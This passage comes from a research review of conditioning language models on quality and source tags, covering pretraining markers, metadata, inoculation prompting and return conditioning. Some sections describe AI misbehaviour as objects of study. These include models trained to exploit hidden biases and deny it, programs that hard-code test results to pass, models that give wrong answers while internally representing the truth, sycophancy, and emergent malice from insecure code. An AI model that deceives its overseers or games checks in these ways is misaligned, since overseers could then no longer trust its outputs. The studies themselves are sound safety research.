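Asking for a good answer lowers the chance of a right one from 60% to 48%, and a student that always gives its most probable answer would switch from the right answer to the wrong one. A source tag avoids this. If half the answers came from a source that is right 80% of the time and half from one that is right 40% of the time, setting the tag to the better source makes the student right 80% of the time, even if that source sounds hesitant.

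Source tags work badly when a source that is good overall is weak in one subject. Suppose 90% of questions are general and 10% are about drug doses. Sources E and F each supply half the answers to both kinds of question, and a scorer approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of right answers under each setting.

| Setting | General questions | Drug doses | All questions |
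|---|---|---|---|
| Source E | 90 | 30 | 84 |
| Source F | 70 | 80 | 71 |
| Pooled student | 80 | 55 | 78 |
| Quality tag set to "good" | 95 | 85 | 94 |

Source E is the obvious choice overall, but it gets most doses wrong, and a student prompted with its tag reproduces those mistakes. The quality tag does better on both kinds of question, but only because this scorer can distinguish right doses from wrong ones. If it approved both equally often, the student's accuracy on doses would stay at the pooled 55%.

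### Good and bad markers in pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested quality tags in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. An automatic scorer rated every sentence, or every line of computer code. The researchers put a "good" marker before each sentence or line that reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. To generate text, they started from the good marker and blocked the bad one. This resembles conditioning on reward in control tasks.

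The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each of the three tasks had its own scorer. A classifier rated how offensive a sentence was, a detector looked for personal information such as names and email addresses, and a style checker counted violations of PEP8, the style guide for Python.

The comparison included ordinary pretraining and four other ways to use the scores. Filtering drops the documents with the lowest average scores and repeats the others until the model has seen the same number of tokens. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of low-scoring text. The last two methods, both from reinforcement learning, give more weight to higher-scoring text.

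On a scale from 0 to 1, the average offensiveness of generated text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with markers. Korbak and colleagues also measured how far each model's predictions were from those of a much larger OpenAI model, as a rough indicator of lost capability. Markers were the only method that no other use of the scores ever beat on both measures at once. Filtering also did well and produced fewer style violations, but it lost the most capability on personal information and on code. A tagged model can learn facts and grammar from a document that filtering would remove, while associating the document's faults with the bad marker.

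The effect of the markers depended on the task. The marked models did slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, and nearly matched them on language-understanding tasks after further training on those tasks. On programming problems checked by running the code, the marked models did worse than ordinarily pretrained ones, and filtering did at least as well as markers. The style checker doesn't test whether a program works, so a good marker doesn't teach the student to favor working programs.

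Marking each sentence or line worked much better than marking whole documents. A source tag can't vary from sentence to sentence when one author wrote the whole document. Adding markers only late in training was less effective than using them throughout. On personal information, the score for unwanted text was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues also left 1% of sentences unmarked, which slightly reduced the loss of capability.

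These results show that a student can learn what a scorer rates highly and produce more of it, but not what happens when the scorer is wrong, because the same scorers that set the markers also graded the generated text. A model that had learned to write insults the classifier misses would have scored very well. Even by the scorers' standard, the markers didn't make the models fully reliable. When another language model searched for prompts that would bring out unwanted text, it kept finding more effective ones through all ten rounds.

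### Tags from a stronger judge

Later work used richer tags and graded the students on questions with right answers. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter language model judge each document on its writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and density, and efficiency. It gave each document an overall rating on a five-level scale and wrote a critique of one or two sentences. The student then trained on the document with either the rating or the critique in front of it.

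A student with 7.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch with ratings, averaged 48.7% across a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.1% for ordinary training. Its score on grade-school math problems rose from 35.8% to 50.2%. In other runs, tagged students matched the scores of ordinary ones with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the judge's. The ordinary students could use the same prefixes at test time, so better prompting alone doesn't explain the gain. Tagged students given no prefix at test time did about as well as ordinary ones, so the benefit depended on asking for high quality.

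Some of the gains from training from scratch may have come from the ratings acting as source tags. In that run, Cui and colleagues put ratings only on one collection of math and code documents, so any rating, even a low one, also identified the collection. The largest gains were on math and code. Giving every document in the collection the same label, regardless of quality, would have separated the effect of source from the effect of quality.

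Further training on example conversations brought smaller average gains, from 0.8 to 1.7 points across three data sets. On a heavily filtered set, math improved and coding got slightly worse. Cui and colleagues suggest that quality varies less in such data, so there is less for the tag to distinguish. The same would apply to labelers who make about the same number of mistakes.

Critiques are closer than ratings to an ideal-labeler tag, because at test time another language model writes a new critique describing excellent work on the kind of task at hand. The student therefore gets a description of quality that may match no document in its training data. Critiques did 2.6 points better on average than other forms of feedback. But the judge was a fully trained model, while the students that learned from its feedback were smaller and often near the start of training. The students may simply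 have benefited from a more capable model's judgment, which a student stronger than all its supervisors would not have.

Other developers use tags to mark text that a student should avoid. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a marker into harmful passages. At test time, their method considers several continuations and drops any after which the student predicts the marker. The share of attacks that got a harmful response fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, but this was the combined effect of the marker, filtering the data, rewriting harmful passages and adding examples of refusals. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when such measures begin. Starting in the middle of pretraining gave the safest models with ordinary generation, but starting at the beginning was best with the search that drops continuations, perhaps because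 the student had longer to learn what the marker means.

Tagging poor text is better than filtering it out only if the text is worth keeping. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that an unfiltered pool of text beat filtered versions only when the model was large enough and trained long enough. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the pool than on four of the filtered sets. Small models may therefore gain less from keeping their worst data under a "bad" tag, although the tag might make that data easier to use.

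### Marking which model wrote the reply

Source tags don't require a judge to rate each example. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared online. Roughly 6,000 were with OpenAI's GPT-4 and the rest were with the weaker GPT-3.5. The format of each conversation named the model that had replied, and at test time the student was always given the GPT-4 format.

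They also weighted the sources, counting each GPT-4 conversation fully in the loss and each GPT-3.5 conversation one tenth as much, so the two sources had about the same total weight (6,000 and 6,400). The weight is a crude reward because it treats every GPT-4 reply as equally good. The table shows the effects of tags and weights separately. Its figures are percentages of comparisons won against older OpenAI models, judged by language models and averaged over three benchmarks.

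| Training data | Equal weights | GPT-3.5 at one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations, no tags | 52.7 | 60.5 |
| All conversations, source tags | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5 | – |
| GPT-3.5 conversations only | 42.8 | – |

Adding 64,000 weaker replies to the 6,000 good ones lowered the score by 12 points without tags but raised it by 9.5 points with them. This fits the earlier results on retinal images. The student could learn a good deal about following instructions from GPT-3.5's conversations without learning to write like GPT-3.5.

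Weights mattered less than tags, and in theory they shouldn't matter at all once tags are present. The formula that Wang and colleagues derive for the ideal student is

p*(y | x, s) ∝ p(y | x, s) · e^(rₛ/β),

where rₛ is the reward for source s and β is a constant. Every reply from one source has the same reward, so the last factor cancels and the ideal student under the GPT-4 tag is the same with or without weights. The 3.3 points that weights added to the tagged student presumably reflect limited data or a limited model.

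Wang and colleagues also checked that the tag changed the replies. The trained student scored much worse when asked for GPT-3.5's replies. But this is the best-labeler setting, since the GPT-4 tag had thousands of training examples. Both labelers were also more capable than the untrained student, and GPT-4 scored 89.3 on the same benchmarks, well above any student.

The comparisons in the table measure which replies a judge prefers. GPT-4 was the judge on two of the three benchmarks and may favor replies that resemble its own, so Wang and colleagues also tried other judges. On standardized exam questions, which have right answers, the tagged student averaged a higher score than Llama 2 had before the extra training, while the other fine-tuned models they tested at that size averaged lower. This is some evidence that the GPT-4 tag did more than bring out a more appealing style, but they compared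 results with and without tags only on the chatbot benchmarks.

### Web addresses as source tags

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and developers usually have the address of each page. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the website in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They calculated the loss only on the document, so the student didn't have to predict the name. For the last 10% they removed the names so that the model would also work without them.

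The tagged student averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks and an ordinary one averaged 55.7%, when both had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens of text. The ordinary student needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the tags cut the data needed by a third. The method also helped at three other model sizes and on two other collections of text. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, although they argue that the results would vary little between runs. The untagged phase was essential, because a student that always had an address in training averaged only 50.3% when it got none at test time.

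Replacing each site's name with a random string gave the same 56.7%. The student can't have used the meaning of the names, so the benefit came from learning which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest that the student may learn to rely more on useful sites, or may just organize what it learns better without knowing which sites are good. Whether a student can learn how reliable a source is without being told is a separate question, which researchers have studied more directly with fine-tuning.

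The meaning of an address can still matter at test time. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable website for each benchmark, such as a quiz site for science questions. Adding these addresses raised the tagged student's average score from 56.7% to 57.2% but barely changed the ordinary student's. Real addresses had a larger effect when the prompt contained no example questions. On commonsense questions, the tagged student scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address made the student's writing less offensive.

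An invented website address resembles a tag for an ideal labeler because none of the training data came from it, but the student can still interpret the familiar words in it. Faster training with source tags is no evidence that a student would understand an ideal-labeler tag, since random strings were just as useful as real addresses in training, and a new random string would have no meaning for the student. Results with invented addresses are only weak evidence, because the address of a quiz site may help by suggesting short factual answers rather than a more accurate source. To demonstrate extrapolation, an invented address would have to produce better results than the best real one.

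### When tagged training hurts

Tags can also make a student worse. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained students on artificial languages. Five two-way choices determined each text's grammar, giving 32 possible grammars, and the tags revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. Half the training texts had no tag. At test time the students had to complete an untagged text grammatically from its opening. The table shows how often they succeeded.

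| Choices revealed by the tags | Opening of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Students trained with detailed tags were poor at working out the grammar from a short opening. With a longer opening they caught up with untagged students, and those whose tags revealed three choices did better. Tagged students predicted the text much more accurately with the tag at test time than without it.

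Always setting a familiar tag avoids this problem. Setting an ideal-labeler tag might not, because a student that can't interpret the tag may do no better than one with no tag. A short question would then give the student little help in deciding which labeler to imitate.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Two studies have directly compared quality tags with source tags. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) trained students with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The tag was the page's full address, a score for its educational value, or both, and 10% of the text had no tag. A developer could easily conclude from the results that source tags are better.

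With no tag at test time and five example questions in each prompt, students trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.6% for quality scores, 46.1% for both tags, and 46.7% for ordinary training. Without the example questions, even addresses made almost no difference, which fits the results of Higuchi and colleagues on short prompts. Fan and colleagues also tried an untagged final phase like that of Gao and colleagues and found no gain on average, possibly because their data and evaluation method differed from Gao's.

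However, the quality score in that experiment was very coarse. The collection contained only pages rated 3 or higher out of 5, and rounding left three possible values, which can convey at most 1.6 bits per page, far less than a full address can. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with scores at least ten times finer. Students trained with fine scores averaged 47.3% and those trained with addresses 47.7%, and either group needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Much of the apparent advantage of source tags had come from their greater detail. Giving students both tags sped up early training, but the final result was about the same as with no tags.

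Those scores measure how tags affect training, since the students answered without them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* also reports scores with tags set at test time. A suitable address raised the average from 47.8% to 48.3%, and asking for the top quality score raised it from 46.6% to 47.0%. The two gains are hard to compare because Fan and colleagues picked an address by hand for each benchmark but used the same quality score for all.

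A fair test of choosing a labeler would have several labelers answer the same questions, including some with known right answers. Every student would start from the same model and train for the same number of steps. The students trained with tags would all see the same answers, with the same share left untagged, and the quality tags and source tags would be about equally detailed. One student would get random tags, to show how much any extra input helps. Others would train only on the best source or only on the highest-scoring answers.

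The developer would also need to use the same clean labels for both methods, to choose the best source in one and to check the scorer in the other, and to count the compute used to run the scorer. The final outputs would have to be graded against the correct answers, not by the scorer. Averages could hide the differences that matter most, so the developer would report separate results for questions where the scorer rates a wrong answer above the right one and for subjects where the best source is weak. To learn anything about an ideal labeler, the developer would also have to test a quality score higher than any in training and a description of a source better than any in training.

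No published experiment appears to meet these conditions. The two studies of web pages come closest, because they keep the model, the text and the amount of training the same. But the web pages aren't different answers to the same question, and a score for educational value doesn't measure whether a page is correct.

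## Fine-tuning experiments with reliable and unreliable sources

Nobody has checked most of what is on the web, so training on web addresses can't show whether a student has learned which sources are right. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing sources. They write correct answers for one source and wrong answers for another, fine-tune a language model on both, and examine what it has learned about each.

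### What a model knows when it answers as Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models on questions with two possible answers. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice, but if it contained Bob, the answer followed a simple rule that can give the wrong one. The table lists Bob's rules for the 12 sets of questions, five of which are arithmetic.

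| Question | What Bob's answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Whether it is the region's most populous city |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Whether its longitude is above zero |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | Whether the answer appears in the passage provided |
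| Is this review positive or negative? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" |
| Did this author write this book? | Whether the author's first name is right |
| Is this sum, difference, product, square or modular sum right? | Whether it is the true result with the first digit raised by one |

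Some of the rules resemble real human mistakes, such as assuming that the largest city is the capital. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, producing 96 models.

A model that gives Bob's wrong answer may no longer compute the right one, or may still compute it internally. To find out which, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers a network computes before its output. They trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice's name in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's name. This imitates a developer who can check only easy answers, and only from a source known to be reliable.

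They scored each probe by the area under its ROC curve and calculated

share of gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the score of one trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. On hard questions, the ceiling averaged 0.87 and the floor 0.53. The best type of probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. When training and testing both included questions of all difficulties, it recovered 89%.

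So the models mostly still represented the right answer internally while giving Bob's wrong one. Probes on the network's middle layers usually recovered the right answer even under Bob's name, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. This is roughly what one would expect from a student that follows the truth-first rule.

However, probes trained on Bob's answers also failed to follow the model's output when Alice's name was in the prompt, which suggests that Bob's answers were still readable there. So the model may instead represent both answers and use the name to choose between them. The training of such a student does not determine what it would do with a third name.

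The probes worked less well in some cases. For capitals and book authors, the floor and ceiling were close together because the models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes. With Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the questions cut the average share of the gap recovered from 63% to 41%. Mallen and colleagues also tried two methods that look for a consistent true/false pattern with almost no labels. Both recovered 54% of the gap using only Alice's easy questions, but 15% and 36% using everyone's questions.

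The experiment's basic limitation as evidence about an ideal-labeler tag is that Alice was in the training data. The probes were trained only on easy questions, but the models had learned from Alice's correct answers to hard ones too. A probe also only reads out an answer that the model represents, whereas a tag has to make the model give that answer. Mallen and colleagues add that a model might never track the truth and instead rely on something that differs from it only on questions nobody can check, as a human simulator would.

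### Learning which source to believe

A student might also learn on its own which source to trust and apply that to new claims. Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

The first stage used facts about famous people, with a meaningless alias in place of each name. Some training examples were definitions, made up of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Others were questions about an alias with their answers, such as what xyz did, answered "Queen". Of the two tags, both random strings, the reliable one marked definitions that always matched the answers, and the unreliable one marked definitions that always contradicted them. If a definition with the unreliable tag paired an alias with Socrates, the answers about that alias were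 false of Socrates. A definition and its questions were separate examples, so the model had to connect them across the training data.

The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model untagged questions about these aliases, and it answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning before fine-tuning, and nothing in the second stage indicated which one to trust, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. It predicted both kinds of definition equally well in training, but made more use of those with the reliable tag when answering.

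They call the differences "small but significant", based on 20 runs. The gap was larger when they asked directly whom an alias stood for. In this family of models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size. They also found the effect in other language models, in a small network trained from scratch on lists of numbers, and in an image classifier.

The student relied on the tags even when the evidence about individual claims contradicted them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often the reliable tag marked right definitions and the unreliable tag marked wrong ones. At 50%, when the tags carried no information, the student ignored them. At 95%, it absorbed the reliable tag's wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's right ones, even though the training questions showed which definitions were wrong. Source tags have the same weakness when a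 good source is bad at one subject.

The second stage also included a third tag that was absent from the first. The model did better on the direct questions when definitions carried this new tag than when they carried the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two stages into one. Perhaps the first stage mainly trained the model to rely less on definitions with the unreliable tag, so it still relied on those with an unfamiliar tag as much as it ordinarily would. In any case, the model's treatment of the familiar tags was a poor predictor of how it would treat a new one.

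They discuss several mechanisms. One involves gradients, the directions in which training examples push a model's parameters. If g(d) is the gradient for a definition and g(q) the gradient for a question about the same alias, their alignment is

cos(g(d), g(q)) = g(d) · g(q) / (|g(d)| |g(q)|).

When the gradients for a definition and a question about it are closely aligned, learning the definition also moves the model toward the right answer. After the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions, this alignment was higher for those with the reliable tag. Small batches may be the cause, since training on them is known to favor parameters for which gradients agree. Larger batches weakened the effect, but they also made the model worse at everything else, so the cause remains uncertain.

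Another possibility is that the model stores definitions with different tags in slightly different places and learns to retrieve mainly from one of them. Probes of the model's activations couldn't identify which tag an alias's definition had carried, so the model probably doesn't recall the tag and then use it to judge whether the definition is reliable. The tags may also have come to mean something like "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this interpretation helpful but don't consider it an explanation, because training didn't reward the model for applying those meanings to new aliases.

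In all these experiments, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training data. Agreement is a good guide to the truth only if the rest of the data is mostly right. In the running example, a student that learned whom to trust this way would probably trust A least, because B and C always agree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern about conspiracy theories, which can seem well supported if enough documents repeat them.

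### Describing the fault instead of the labeler

Inoculation prompting comes closer to asking for a labeler who isn't in the data. The developer fine-tunes with an added instruction in the prompts that asks for the fault in the training answers, then leaves the instruction out at test time. Two 2025 papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, tested the idea independently.

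Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on correct answers to math problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. With no added instruction, the model learned both behaviors. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English at test time, often in capitals. No training answer was in English, so the student behaved like a labeler who had produced none of the fine-tuning data.

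The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the fault less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model gives a faulty answer a probability of 2% without the instruction and 80% with it. The instruction then reduces the loss on that answer from 5.6 bits to 0.3 bits, so the model can keep its usual behavior for prompts without the instruction. This helps only if that usual behavior is already better, as it was when GPT-4.1 answered English questions in English.

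One of the experiments by Wichers and colleagues resembles training on a biased labeler. They fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters to predict the scores of restaurant reviews, from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 2 or less. The test data had the opposite pattern, so a student that had learned to favor ambiance would do badly. When the training prompts stated that reviews about ambiance score higher, the student regained most of the accuracy lost to the pattern. Prompts that named a different feature, such as food, worked much worse. Wichers and colleagues created the bias by choosing which reviews to include, though, so the individual scores were correct.

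In another experiment, the student learned only from faulty programs, which passed the one test shown in the prompt by hard-coding its result. The training instructions asked for such programs. With two of the four instructions, the student still performed better at test time than the model had before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still learned to write valid code and follow instructions.

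This approach might help with shared errors. Suppose that A, B and C get the last 10 questions wrong because they all believe the same myth. A developer who knew about the myth could describe it in the training prompts without finding the questions it affects. The student would still need to know the right answers from earlier training. And if the developer believes the myth too, they won't know to describe it. Wichers and colleagues list the need to know the fault in advance as a limitation.

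The instruction must also be meaningful to the student. Models fine-tuned on insecure code can become malicious even in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues largely prevented this by calling the model "a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts. A random string did not have this effect, and neither did a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the fault. In pretraining, by contrast, random strings had worked as well as real website names.

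A learned source tag can stand for a labeler's habit, but not dependably. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to answer in capitals when the prompt said it was Alice and in Spanish when it said it was Bob. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals, with one of the two names in the prompt. Bob's name prevented the model from picking up Spanish about as well as the plain instruction did, but Alice's name was less effective than the plain instruction at preventing it from picking up capitals.

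Wording matters a great deal even with ordinary instructions. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on math conversations in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with users who were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. They recommend choosing instructions that strongly bring out the unwanted behavior from the model before fine-tuning. How strongly an instruction did so correlated with its later success in four cases, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, but the method failed in a fifth case, where none of the instructions brought out the behavior at all.

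The fault also doesn't disappear, since Tan and colleagues could bring it back with other prompts, including some that didn't ask for it. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the student more likely to misbehave when told to. Their preliminary results also suggest that longer training may weaken the protection.

Inoculation can suppress good habits along with bad ones. With GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also made the model learn capitals less well. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of this and related defenses, found that inoculation suppressed accompanying traits more when the training loss covered the prompt as well as the reply. A developer who wants to remove a labeler's bias but keep the labeler's skill would have to check that the bias is gone and the skill remains.

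### An honest persona that reviews the answer

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) add an honest source to a model that may be hiding something. They train a small set of extra parameters that stay switched off while the model writes its reply. A special marker and a short instruction then switch them on. The model, now acting as an "honest persona", reviews its reply and ends with a verdict of pass or fail.

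Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reviews used for training. Dietz and colleagues showed it replies that the student had written under a neutral instruction and under one that encouraged a fault, and told it which was which. They did this because the persona could otherwise match the reviews by simulating a reader who sees only the reply, which would be the human simulator again, with an AI system in place of the human.

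The experiment tested the method on a model with 70 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to exploit a set of invented biases and to deny doing so. The biases included mentioning countries' populations where they weren't relevant. Half the replies in the test showed one of the biases. The table gives the percentage of replies with a bias, and of replies without one, that each reviewer judged correctly.

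| Reviewer | Biased replies | Clean replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, no honest persona | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| An ordinary version of the model | 46.1 | 98.3 | 72.2 |
| Honest persona | 96.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 |

Dietz and colleagues compare their 96% overall accuracy with a baseline of nearly zero that covers only biased replies. In overall accuracy, the model alone scored 50% and an outside reviewer scored 72.2%. The improvement is still large, and the persona's reviews often named the specific invented bias, which an outside reviewer had no way of knowing. However, they trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four instructions.

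The persona's skill extended to faults that its training had not covered. A version trained without any of the topics related to these biases also scored 96.0%. In a separate test with a smaller model, the persona judged 90.6% of replies on new topics correctly, compared with 81.0% for probes. However, the persona detected made-up statistics very badly unless its training had covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false. For the same reason, an honest persona would probably not report a shared error that the student had come to believe.

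Some of the persona's accuracy also comes from surface clues. To estimate how much, Dietz and colleagues trained one persona on its own model's replies and another on a different model's replies. When they mismatched the instructions and replies in the test, accuracy fell by 9.2 points for the first persona and 4.5 for the second. The second persona could not have known the reasons behind replies its model didn't write, so Dietz and colleagues attribute the 4.7-point difference to the first persona's knowledge of its own reasoning. By this rough estimate, self-knowledge and surface clues contribute about equally.

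The honest persona had thousands of training examples from a reviewer with inside information, so it is a trained source rather than an ideal labeler. It also reports faults in a reply instead of supplying a better one. Knowing that an answer is wrong is nearly the same as knowing the right one for a yes/no question, but for a medical diagnosis it may not get the developer much closer.

### Asking for better answers only at test time

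A developer could skip the tags, train on the labels, and ask for better answers afterwards, for example by telling the student to answer as an expert would. Wichers and colleagues used similar requests as a comparison. After ordinary training on the math conversations, they used seven different instructions to warn the model at test time that the user might be wrong. Even the best one made the model only slightly less likely to agree with wrong users. On the restaurant reviews, telling the model that scores could take any value regardless of category also made little difference.

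Those instructions pointed to the fault, but a request for an expert's answer doesn't. A student that has learned to give high scores for ambiance may well predict that an expert would do the same. The request seems more promising for questions on which the student has read both experts and amateurs and seen them disagree, because it has some basis for predicting how an expert's answer would differ.

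## Games and control tasks in which the model is asked for more skill than it saw

A game's result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so researchers can train a model on weak play, ask it for stronger play, and measure how much better it plays. Some tag each recorded game with its final score, which is a quality tag. Others use the player's rating, which is closer to a source tag because it describes the player rather than the game.

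### Asking for a high score

In reinforcement learning, a program called a policy chooses actions, an action may earn a reward, and the sum of the rewards is the return. Policies usually improve by trial and error. If only recordings of earlier attempts are available, a developer can turn the problem into supervised learning with a method called return conditioning. For each step t of a recording that ends at step T, the developer adds up the rewards from that step on,

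Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T,

and trains the policy to predict the recorded action from the current situation and Gₜ. At test time nobody knows the later rewards, so the user fills in the return they want. If the user asks for 100 and the policy has earned 30, it continues with a request for 70.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used this method with the kind of network that underlies language models. They varied the requested return widely, and on every task the policy earned more when they asked for more. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the requested and earned returns matched almost perfectly. On some games, including Seaquest, they could ask for more than the best return in the recordings, and they concluded that the method is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". But on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100, the policy's main result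 on Seaquest was 2.5. The extrapolation probably took place at a level of play where there are many easy ways to improve.

In another of their tasks, the policy has to pick up a key in one room, cross a second room and reach a door in a third. Random movement succeeds 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 episodes of random movement, the policy succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked for success. It did far better than the average episode in its training data, but it did not extrapolate, because some of those episodes were successful. A policy trained only on the successful episodes, without returns, did about as well (95.1%).

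When recordings are scarce, throwing away the bad ones can hurt performance. On four Atari games, Chen and colleagues compared return conditioning with plain imitation of all the recordings and of the best 10%, using the same scale as for Seaquest.

| Game | All recordings, with returns | All recordings, no returns | Best 10%, no returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
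| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The policy seems to have learned things from the poor recordings that it could use when asked for a high score, much as tagged GPT-3.5 conversations helped a student imitate GPT-4. On simulated robots, where recordings were more plentiful, imitating the best 10% of them worked about as well as return conditioning.

### Combining the good parts of two attempts

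A policy may have to combine parts of different recordings to do better than all of them. A two-step game with invented rewards and two recordings shows why return conditioning can fail at this. The player first chooses left or right. Both choices lead to the same place, where the player chooses up or down.

| First action | Reward | Second action | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | Up | 1 | 1 |
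| Right | 1 | Down | 0 | 1 |

The best plan is to go right and then up, for a return of 2. But in the recordings, left and right at the start of the game are each paired with a return of 1, so if the user asks for 2, the policy has no basis for preferring right. If it chose at random, it would average 1.5 at best. The recordings include every action in every situation, so a method that estimated the value of each step separately would find the best plan.

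Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove a general result of this kind in *Free from Bellman Completeness*. For any return-conditioned method that looks only at the current step, there is a game without randomness in which the method falls at least half a point short of the best return, even when every action is recorded in every situation. Their proof uses two games that produce identical training data once the rewards are added up. The example above can be paired with a game in which left earns 1 and right earns nothing. If that game's two recordings were "left, then down" and "right, then up", the policy would get the same training examples as before, but the correct first move would now be left.

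Remembering earlier steps doesn't help a policy choose its first move. Zhou and colleagues extend their result to policies that remember earlier steps, such as Decision Transformer, by assuming that a policy given an unfamiliar request imitates a random mixture of its recordings. Someone who expects extrapolation to work would dispute this assumption, because it rules out that the policy has learned how actions change as the requested return increases.

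Their experiments suggest that the assumption is often nearly true. In a maze, half the recordings reached the goal by a detour, and the other half followed the start of a shortcut and stopped. The recordings had an average return of 40.7 and a highest return of 71.8. Decision Transformer earned 57.2, less than the best recording. In three robot-arm tasks, each recording showed either the first or the second half of the job, and Decision Transformer never completed any of the tasks.

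Zhou and colleagues got better results by first generating the high-return examples that the recordings lacked. They trained one model to predict how the maze responds to actions and another to imitate the recorded behavior, then used both to simulate new attempts. They kept only the attempts with a predicted return higher than any in the recordings and trained a return-conditioned policy on those. It scored 91.5 in the maze and completed the robot tasks 48% to 68% of the time. But the policy no longer had to extrapolate, because its training data now included high returns.

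Labels for long answers can cause the same difficulty. Suppose one tutor sets up equations well but solves them carelessly, and another does the opposite. If both get the same overall rating, a student that learns from ratings of whole solutions can't tell whose setup to follow when asked for a better solution than either tutor wrote.

### When a high score was luck

If the outcome depends partly on chance, a high return doesn't show that the player chose well. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions, each taken in a third of the recordings. One is safe and always earns 1. Another is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of its heavy losses. The third is also a gamble, but never earns exactly 1. Among the recordings that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third won the first gamble. A policy asked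 for a return of 1 copies those proportions and earns an average of

(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Recordings of lost gambles carry a different tag, so the policy never learns from them how to act when it is asked for 1.

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a policy of this kind can reliably deliver a requested result only if knowing the result reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. They therefore sort recordings into groups that don't reveal how lucky a recording was, and tag each recording with its group's average return. In the gambling example, a group could contain every recording with the same action, so won and lost gambles get the same tag. The table shows the best average results on three tasks where the highest possible average is 1.

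| Task | Tagged with its own return | Tagged with the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
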